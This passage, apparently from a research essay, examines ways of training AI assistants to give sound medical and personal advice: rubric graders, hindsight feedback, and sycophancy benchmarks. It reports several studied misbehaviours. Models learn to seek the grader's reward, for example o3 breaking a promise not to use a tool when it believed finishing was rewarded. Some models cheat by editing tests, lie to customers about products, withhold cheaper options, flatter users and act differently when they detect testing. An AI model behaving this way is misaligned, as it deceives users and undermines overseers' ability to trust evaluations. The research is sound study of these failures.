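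This only works if the grader applies the criteria as a doctor would. OpenAI had physicians judge replies against the same criteria that its grader, GPT-4.1, used, and found that the model agreed with a physician about as often as another physician did. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for one doctor, but not for a panel that has discussed a difficult case. Other people who run the test may use a weaker grader, since the default in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open version of the test, is the small model GPT-4o-mini.

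A rubric does help a grader. Gunjal and colleagues took practitioner-approved answers to about 3,000 HealthBench prompts and made a deliberately altered copy of each. Graders of every size scored the approved answer above the altered copy more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest graders improved most.

### What doctors agree on

Scores depend heavily on how many doctors agreed on the criteria. OpenAI reports that its o3 model scored 59.8% on the full test and 92.8% on a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated. The criteria doctors agree on may be the basics, which a capable model already gets right. But much of the remaining difference between models therefore depends on what one physician thought important about a given conversation.

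A later version of the test, HealthBench Professional, addresses this by using more doctors. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) built it around the tasks clinicians bring to a chatbot. At least three physicians adjudicated every example over three rounds of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). In about a third of the examples, physicians were trying to make a model fail.

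Soskin Hicks and colleagues also had specialists answer every task, with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (2026) that GPT-5.4 scored higher than these doctors when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that OpenAI launched alongside the test. Because a rubric measures what a reply contains, a specialist writing to a colleague may lose marks for leaving out points that both of them take for granted.

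More review makes the criteria more reliable and more expensive. A developer can afford three doctors per example for a test of a few thousand conversations, but probably not for every prompt in a training run.

Rubrics can also encourage padding. In the example above, the explained correction would score 100% if it added a list of emergency symptoms. It could then add paragraphs on salt, exercise and home monitors without losing points, because the rubric doesn't penalize length. An assistant can't see the criteria, so covering every possible topic is a sensible way to collect points, but the user gets a much longer answer than the four sentences they needed. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*. That discourages padding, although a fixed adjustment also penalizes paragraphs the user needs.

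### Turning rubrics into a reward signal

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used rubrics to train a model as well as to test it. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads a question together with a reference answer, and writes a rubric. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 replies to the question.
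3. GPT-4o-mini grades each reply against the rubric.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely.

The researchers tried two ways of combining the criteria. In the explicit version, the grader checks each criterion separately, and a program adds up the weights of those the reply meets and divides by the total weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. In the implicit version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the reply a single mark from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall, but with it, it is harder to see why a reply got its mark.

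The paper's main result is a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over a model trained on marks from 1 to 10 that the grader gave without a rubric or reference answer. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment to measure the effects of the method's components separately. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, using the implicit version for all the rubrics.

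| How the model learnt | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from 1 to 10, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Marks from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the grader a good reference answer accounts for 7.8 points of the improvement, and turning that answer into a rubric adds another 4.2. Rubrics written without a reference answer did only 0.3 points better than simple marks given with one, although the paper says they "significantly" surpassed them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from expert knowledge, in whatever form the grader receives it. Doctors may not have to write the criteria themselves, since model-written rubrics based on a reference answer did about as well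 as the physicians' own.

GPT-4o-mini graded the replies in both the main experiment's training and its HealthBench test. A model that had learnt to write replies this grader scores highly would do better on the test even if its medical answers had not improved. Counting thumbs-up ratings to test a model trained on thumbs-up ratings has the same weakness. The best independent evidence comes from separate models that the researchers trained on science questions and tested on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Rubrics improved accuracy there too, by up to 7% in relative terms.

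### A rubric that rewards the wrong dose

One of the training rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' paper shows how sensible criteria can add up to a bad score. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

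Suppose the model in training writes two replies. The short reply is just "About 150 mEq." The long reply works through the formula, cites the patient's weight and blood results, describes the acidosis as severe and in need of careful treatment, and recommends all 780 mEq. With the explicit weights, they score as follows:

| Criterion, in brief | Weight | Short, right dose | Long, wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
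| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the working, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Notes severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring the risk of a full dose | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
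| Total, out of 5.3 | | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Score | | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The reply that recommends five times the reference dose scores slightly higher. A complete and correct reply would score 1, higher than both, but the model may not write one. A developer could prevent this ranking by giving no reward to any reply that fails a criterion on which the patient's safety depends.

The pitfall's wording is also a problem. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting one earns credit, but this one begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A grader that took this literally would give the dangerous reply the 0.9 for omitting those risks, raising its score to 0.55.

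Their other experiments also suggest that the weights and pitfalls need improvement. When they removed the importance labels, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. They suggest that writing a useful pitfall requires predicting how a model will go wrong, which often takes human expertise. But anyone can find a backwards criterion by reading it, whereas a conventional reward model's preference for agreement is spread across millions of numbers, and Sharma and colleagues had to run experiments to detect it.

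### A small share of rubrics in a large training run

OpenAI tested a similar idea on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty and avoiding unnecessary risk. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, each with its own criteria.

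In one example, a user writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. The criteria reward the assistant for clearly retracting the claim, for not inventing another citation, and for separating the evidence on Crohn's from the evidence on ulcerative colitis, a related disease.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. The baseline model was trained with the same amount of computing, but only on standard data. The model trained with the conversations scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not trained for, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. It also improved substantially on HealthBench,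 where physicians had written the criteria.

In another experiment, the 5% was all health conversations. The model improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). Training a model to be honest about medicine may make it more honest about other subjects. That would reduce the cost considerably, because developers would not need a rubric for every kind of question.

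The baseline received more standard data, not the same conversations scored by rater preference, so the experiment shows that the method as a whole helped but not how much the rubrics contributed. The effect may also depend on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

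### Does the model learn to please the grader?

A sceptic could argue that rubrics replace one kind of approval with another, because the assistant is now trying to score well with the grader instead of pleasing the user. As long as the grader rewards good medical advice, nobody can tell from the replies whether the assistant is aiming for good advice or a high score. The difference appears when the grader is wrong, or when the assistant infers that nobody is grading.

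In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate the two. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They measured it by changing that belief and observing the model's behaviour.

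Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'. The researchers ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users.

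The documents had to give the two parties opposite preferences. In early trials they described only one party's wishes, and models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that wrote code in the grader's favourite style could therefore have been trying to help the user.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed much less during the run when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular rather than to instructions in general.

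Code style is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete its work. One copy had learnt that the grader rewarded finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy had learnt the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
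|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it under that belief would have concluded that training had improved its character. The pattern also appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

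The method gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were already known. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tasks by editing the tests. In one comparison of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the original and only 15 for the cheating version, which matched Redwood's impression that this version had learned to cheat less strongly.

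Højmark and colleagues point out that the o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The grader in their documents checked code automatically, so the experiment doesn't show that medical rubrics have the same effect. The versions they tested also had no safety training, unlike the o3 that customers used.

The effect may not be general, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on checkable rewards, and found no such change. Yang and colleagues had found that Olmo 3 agreed more with users' opinions after the same training. Apparently, a model can become more agreeable during this training without becoming a reward-seeker, so developers need to test for both.

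Other experiments suggest that models can learn to seek reward under the right conditions. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained models that could see their own score, as a software agent might see a balance or a performance dashboard. The models learnt to pursue the displayed number over the real task, even in fields their training had not covered.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

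Developers usually train on many kinds of task so that a model learns general skills instead of narrow tricks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as working out what the grader rewards.

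As a simplified example, suppose a training run has 100 updates, and each update makes any habit that earned a reward 10% stronger. A narrow habit, such as reciting the dosing formula, earns a reward in one kind of task. The general habit of working out what the grader scores highly earns a reward in every kind, but starts out 1,000 times weaker.

| Kinds of task | Updates that strengthen a narrow habit | Final strength of a narrow habit | Final strength of the general habit |
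|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 117 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.6 | 14 |

The general habit benefits from all 100 updates whether there are two kinds of task or ten. The narrow habits remain stronger than the general one when there are two kinds, but with ten, each gets too little training to do so. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, follows similar reasoning and adds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to dominate.

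Good habits such as checking facts and admitting uncertainty also raise scores in many kinds of task if the graders reward them, which may be why a small amount of health training improved OpenAI's model in other areas. Training on varied tasks favours general strategies over narrow ones, but it doesn't determine which general strategy the model learns. Honest advice and reward-seeking get the same score when the grader is right, so reward-seeking has an advantage mainly when the grader makes mistakes.

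### Better graders, mixed rewards and outside audits

If grading mistakes give reward-seeking its advantage, one answer is to reduce them. More doctors could review each rubric, stronger models could apply it, and developers could look for replies that score well but read badly, like the bicarbonate one. Better grading would also improve the advice directly. But in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues warn that even a perfect grader would not fully solve the problem. A model that had learnt to aim for a high score could still behave differently when it thought it wasn't being graded.

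Developers can also combine several rewards, so that a reply that fools one grader fails with another. Some evidence suggests this produces better models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a study that used answer keys for questions with known answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either reward alone. The survey also describes rubrics that catch bad reasoning even when the final answer is correct, which an answer key would miss.

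Combining rewards protects against a grader's mistakes only if the other rewards don't share them. Two language models trained on similar data may both score a long, confident reply too highly, so using both would add little. An answer key, a doctor's spot check or a patient's later blood pressure is more likely to reveal what the models miss. The weight given to each reward also matters, as OpenAI learnt from its April 2025 update.

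The remaining safeguard is to test the model in ways that don't affect its reward. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking saved versions of the model for reward-seeking throughout training, since a finished model may look the same whether it follows its developers or its grader. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that outside organisations should assess training runs as a standard part of safety work.

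Such audits are difficult because capable models can often detect that someone is testing them. When Højmark and colleagues stated in a prompt that the grader and the user favoured different styles of code, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and chose the user's style. They therefore taught the models their beliefs through training documents instead, but they are unsure whether this will keep working once models can detect that too. A developer also has to avoid using a good audit as a training target, because rewarding the model for passing would teach it to satisfy the audit as it would any other grader.

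## Judging advice by how it turns out

Experts who write a rubric have to predict what will help, because nobody has followed the advice yet. A developer could also ask users for feedback once the results are known. The user who stopped their blood-pressure tablets might give the assistant's praise a thumbs-up on Monday but feel differently on Friday, after a nurse takes a reading. If training used only Friday's rating, the assistant would gain little by making the user feel good on Monday.

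Real outcomes can be slow, and a developer can't ethically let people come to harm to collect their ratings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes simulating the consequences of the advice and showing them to the rater.

### Why immediate ratings reward false hope

Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how it will work out, and the guess depends partly on what the assistant has just told them. The assistant can therefore raise its rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. In simplified form:

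immediate rating = benefit the user expects after hearing the assistant

hindsight rating = benefit that followed from what the user did

The assistant's words still affect the hindsight rating because they influence the user's decision, but a false promise no longer raises the rating once the rater can see that it was false. The rater in RLHS sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming manner may still influence the rating.

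Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings get closer to the ideal as the rater sees further ahead. They assume that later benefits count for less, by a discount factor γ for each step. If the rater sees N steps, the unseen future can change the comparison between two assistants by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (best possible step − worst possible step) / (1 − γ)

Suppose each step is a month worth between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, so a perfect future is worth 10. With no hindsight (N = 0), as in ordinary RLHF, the unseen months could change the comparison by up to 9 points. With 12 months of hindsight the limit is about 2.5, and with 48 months it is about 0.06. However, the same discount gives a stroke two years from now only 8% of the weight of one today. A developer who chooses a steep discount needs less hindsight because late harm counts for little in the calculation.

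### The customer who wanted an 8K television

The main experiment takes place in a simulated shop:

1. A customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and would like to pay as little as possible. The chatbot can see the details of three products, but the customer has to ask for them.
2. The customer talks to the chatbot, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A simulator reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
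4. The customer compares the service with that of a second shop and picks the better one. Training uses these choices in the same way as ordinary rater preferences.

The comparison model, labelled RLHF in the paper, learnt from choices made without step 3. Language models played the customers in both versions, so the training used no human ratings.

In one of the paper's examples, television A costs $1,860 and has 8K resolution, B costs $1,010 and has no resolution listed, and C costs $1,438 and has 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate choices told the customer that B had 8K and was the cheapest option, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended C.

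Liang and colleagues measured real benefit with a score of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that fails the requirement. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

They trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of task. The larger Llama-3.1-70B acted as both customer and simulator. These are the results for Llama-2-7B after reinforcement learning, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

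| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the small model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the first chatbot were very satisfied, but they would have done better to buy nothing. Judging the advice in hindsight made it useful, but only modestly. The score of 0.18 is much closer to the score for buying nothing than to the score for always finding the best suitable product. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

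The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service, learnt whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
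| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the honest chatbot about as much as the misleading one, whereas the simulated customers had been far happier with the misleading one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings had no detectable correlation with how well things turned out for them.

The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, used replies written in advance, and didn't put participants' own money at stake. Customers also had no way to check the chatbot's claims, which made lying unusually effective. Someone buying a real television can look up its resolution, so ordinary training may do less damage outside the study.

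Training in the shop had some effect elsewhere. On TrustLLM, a general test of trustworthiness, hindsight training raised Llama-3-8B's average score for avoiding hallucinations from 0.44 to 0.50, while immediate feedback left it at 0.43. Its sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667, so learning not to lie about products apparently does little to stop a model from adapting its answers to users' preferences.

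One model trained with hindsight also learnt to withhold information. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The model mentioned only A, and the customer bought it. The simulator had revealed only whether the chosen product was suitable, so the customer never learnt about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle hindsight", which reveals full information about every option. A simulator can provide that, but in real life people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

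### Later work on hindsight

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested the models that Liang and colleagues had trained on immediate feedback, and reports that this training made them systematically more indifferent to the truth. This supports the diagnosis but is not an independent replication, because the models were the same.

Another method takes its hindsight from real conversations. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a judge model examines what immediately follows a reply, either the user's next message or the result of a software tool. If this shows how the reply could have been better, the judge writes a short hint for training. A failed program is a real outcome that doesn't depend on the user's approval. But the user's next message often shows only whether they liked the reply. The user who stopped their tablets would probably thank the assistant for its praise, and the judge would then have no reason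 to write a hint.

Researchers can also ask raters to think further ahead. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had people rank advice twice, once by what the person seeking it would most want now and once by what would help them in the longer term. This method is quick and separates comforting advice from useful advice. But both rankings are predictions, so persuasive advice could still mislead the raters about the longer term.

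### What Claude's users liked and later regretted

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap between immediate and later judgement in real use. It used 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations and summarised the patterns so that researchers did not have to read private messages. On a test set, more than 95% of the classifications were within one severity level of a human's.

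The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely show this directly, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

| Kind of distortion | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
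| Reality | Claude confirms that a user is the target of a conspiracy | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | Claude writes a romantic message and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The severe rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column also includes cases where the potential was only moderate. Its figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

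Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Claude distorted users' picture of reality most often through sycophantic validation and less often through outright invention.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average in conversations with signs that the user had actually made a distorted value judgement or taken a distorted action. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me".

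The drop is weaker evidence for delayed feedback than it looks. The researchers often identified these cases because the user expressed regret, so low ratings are not surprising. People also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less directive reply.

Users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still gave more thumbs-up than average. Most still expressed those beliefs, even when they had lost money or damaged relationships. Asking them for another rating later would not help unless something had changed their minds. In the simulated shop, the customer always learnt the truth before giving the second rating. A user who thinks the neighbours are spying on them may never get such a correction, so training on later ratings could reward Claude for confirming the belief.

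Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a standard reward model would discourage disempowering replies. They selected 360 invented conversations designed to provoke such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and picked among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking from more replies did not substantially change the share that were disempowering, so the reward model offered little protection, though raw thumbs ratings might have been worse. The grader was noisy and sometimes treated two replies with the same advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

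### Measuring what happened

A developer who wants to train on real outcomes has to follow users after the conversation ends. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offer at least one optional mode trained partly on delayed results, such as reduced regret and progress towards a user's goals. The paper acknowledges the credit-assignment problem from reinforcement learning. If someone's life improves after three months of conversations, it is hard to tell which replies helped, or whether any did. Training then tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful, which is usually immediate approval.

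Luck makes advice even harder to judge by its outcome. In an invented example, 3% of users have a stroke within five years if the assistant praises them for stopping their blood-pressure tablets, and 2% do if it corrects them. The praise is worse advice, but 97% of the users who receive it won't have a stroke in that time. A developer would have to follow about 3,800 users in each group for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A blood-pressure reading after a month would be quicker and less subject to chance, but it would only be a proxy for strokes.

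The developer would also have to assign replies at random, because otherwise the people who receive praise may differ from those who receive a correction. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week study of chatbot use. The kinds of use that researchers assigned had no significant effect on outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The heavier use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Random assignment would remove this ambiguity in the case of the tablets, but the developer would have to deliberately praise some users for a dangerous decision.

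Advice may also have no measurable effect. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI about matters such as health and careers, and later reported following its advice. Anderson and colleagues cite the same work and note that the participants' well-being did not improve. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a charitable donation with an AI or another person, or decide without advice. Participants rated the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. Training that rewarded high ratings would have strongly favored the AI's advice over the human advisers', while a reward based on donations would have favored neither.

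Simulation avoids the waiting and the ethical problem, but the developer has to trust the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can make mistakes without giving the assistant a reason to lie, as long as the simulator has no access to the conversation and the assistant's claims can't influence it. This explains why even the small model worked fairly well as a simulator. In the shop, though, it only had to compare a product's listed features with the customer's requirement. Predicting what happens to a person who stops taking a drug is much harder. If the simulator wrongly assumed that people who feel fine have normal blood pressure, it would predict that they stay healthy, and training would reward the praise.

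Simulated people have to behave realistically too. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared training on whole conversations with simulated users to training on single replies in real conversations. Training on whole conversations consistently did as well or better only with the simulator that behaved enough like a human. In the RLHS study, Llama-3.1-70B's actions matched those of human shoppers 95% of the time, but nobody has shown that it could predict whether a frightened patient will call their doctor.

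Even with a perfect simulator, developers would still have to choose which outcome to reward. A lower reading is a good result for most people with high blood pressure, but a user may have stopped taking their tablets because they caused dizziness and falls. Rewarding only the lower reading would favour advice to start taking them again. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that the user's goal determines the measure, and that developers should set the measure before the assistant gives any advice. Where people reasonably disagree about the goal, Kazeev and Phan treat the choice as a legitimate trade-off between values. In this example, the assistant would first have to ask what the user wanted to achieve, which may be both a lower risk of stroke and less dizziness.

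### When a lie produces the best outcome

Kazeev and Phan favour training on outcomes over approval, because flattering a rater doesn't improve an outcome such as a blood-pressure reading. But they warn that a system trained only on outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. People often do better with beliefs that are somewhat too optimistic. A patient who has too much faith in a treatment may take it more reliably, and a runner who overestimates their ability may keep training for a marathon. Misleading discouragement can help too, since leaving out encouraging facts might persuade someone to abandon a hopeless business plan.

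With health advice, even a hindsight rating might reward a lie. If an exaggerated warning sent a user to a doctor who found dangerously high blood pressure, the user would probably be grateful and rate the advice highly. The RLHS experiments could not reveal this problem, because customers in their shop did best when they knew the truth about the products.

Kazeev and Phan reply that honesty must limit what the assistant may do to get a good outcome, rather than be weighed against that outcome. They call sycophancy and paternalism mirror images, since a sycophantic assistant deceives to win approval and a paternalistic one deceives to improve results. Under their rule, the assistant chooses the most effective honest reply, and it can decline to answer if it can't find an acceptable one. They would keep the rule even if people, after careful reflection, endorsed some well-meant deception.

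The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the outcome is whether the user calls their doctor, and the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for any dishonest reply. The shares below are invented:

| Reply about the tablets | Users who call | Reward with a penalty of 0.1 | Reward with a penalty of 0.3 | Honesty as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate warning | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
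| Accurate warning, plus an offer to draft a message to the doctor | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "You will probably have a stroke this week" | 85% | 0.75 | 0.55 | Excluded |

With a penalty of 0.1, training favours the lie. With 0.3 it favours honesty, but only for these users. If a more stubborn group called 30% of the time after either accurate warning and 85% of the time after the lie, the lie would again score higher, at 0.55 to 0.30. A large enough benefit from lying will outweigh any fixed penalty. The constraint rules out lying whatever the benefit, and still leaves the assistant free to improve the outcome by making the call easier.

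An absolute rule against lying also has a drawback. In the table, 15 more users in every hundred would call their doctor if the assistant lied, and some of them might avoid a stroke. Kazeev and Phan accept that loss. One practical argument for their position is that people eventually notice false alarms. A user who gets through the week without a stroke may ignore the next warning, even if it is accurate. Measuring the outcome after a single phone call would miss this harm, but a longer study might detect it. The argument doesn't apply to lies that nobody discovers, so the case for an absolute rule has to rest partly on the user's right to decide using true information.

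The rule is also harder to apply to omissions than to false statements. Kazeev and Phan count misleading or strategically incomplete answers as dishonest, but they let an assistant choose its framing, its emphasis and when to introduce a fact, as an honest doctor would. If the user asks, "Am I about to have a stroke?" and the assistant believes that the risk is small this week but grows over the years, it has to say so, even though the user may then put off the call. If the user doesn't ask, the assistant could lead with the danger of stroke and never mention how unlikely it is this week. The definition alone doesn't settle whether that is reasonable emphasis or a strategic omission.

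Training also needs a way to detect violations. Kazeev and Phan suggest checking whether the confidence a model expresses matches its internal probabilities when testers reword the question. This could catch the claim that a stroke is probable this week, if the model's own estimate were far lower. It would be less likely to catch a reply made up of true but one-sided facts. If such replies got more users to call and always passed the check, training would make them more common. The grader would then again need a list of facts a reply must include.

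## Relationship advice graded against a written standard of conduct

A grader can check medical advice for the facts a good reply must include, but advice about a quarrel rests on few facts that anyone can check. The assistant hears one person's account and can't question the other person. Suppose a user writes: "My sister isn't speaking to me because I missed her engagement dinner. Work ran late and I forgot to text. She's overreacting, isn't she?" The assistant might reply in any of these ways:

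- Agreement: "Yes. You had to work, and she should understand that."
- Condemnation: "No. You were selfish, and you owe her an apology."
- Candid support: "It's painful when your sister won't talk to you. I've only heard your side, but she may have spent the evening wondering where you were. You couldn't help working late, but you could have texted, and apologising for that might be a good start."

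Anthropic has tried to train Claude to give advice more like the third reply, using a long document about Claude's character and conduct as the standard.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a benchmark for sycophancy in questions that have no answer key. They borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. They define social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much, and they measure four forms of it:

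- Validation: telling users that their feelings or views are justified.
- Indirectness: hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance.
- Framing: accepting the user's description of the problem without questioning it.
- Moral sycophancy: siding with whichever party to a conflict happens to be asking.

For the first three, GPT-4o labels each reply as showing the behaviour or not, and the score is a simple difference:

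score = share of the model's replies showing the behaviour − share of human replies showing it

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and September 2025. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the models protected the user's self-image far more than people did when answering the same requests.

| Behaviour | Models, on average | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 72% | 22% |
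| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

GPT-4o's labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time, so the gaps are too large to be labelling errors. But the human answers are only a baseline, and an internet stranger who offers no sympathy isn't necessarily giving better advice. The candid reply about the sister would probably count as validating because of its first sentence.

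The researchers also took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, which made agreement harder to defend. The gap was just as wide on these posts, with the models protecting the poster's face 46 percentage points more than the human commenters did.

A model might disagree with Reddit's voters because it applies different moral standards, not because it flatters the user. To distinguish these explanations, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which the voters had judged the poster not in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. They asked each model for a one-word verdict on both versions. In 48% of the conflicts, on average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini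 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

This test works without anyone knowing who was right, since a model that clears both parties is siding with whoever asks. But GPT-4o may have softened or dropped a damaging detail when it retold a story, in which case clearing both narrators could be reasonable. The one-word format also prevents the model from giving the sensible answer that one account isn't enough. And a model would get a perfect score by condemning everyone, or by blaming the injured party every time, because the test penalizes only clearing both parties.

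An assistant can give a consistent verdict and still accept much of the user's framing. It could tell the user that she was wrong to miss the dinner, for example, but still assume that her sister was overreacting. In their full replies, GPT-5 accepted both parties' framing in 81% of the conflicts and Claude in 59%.

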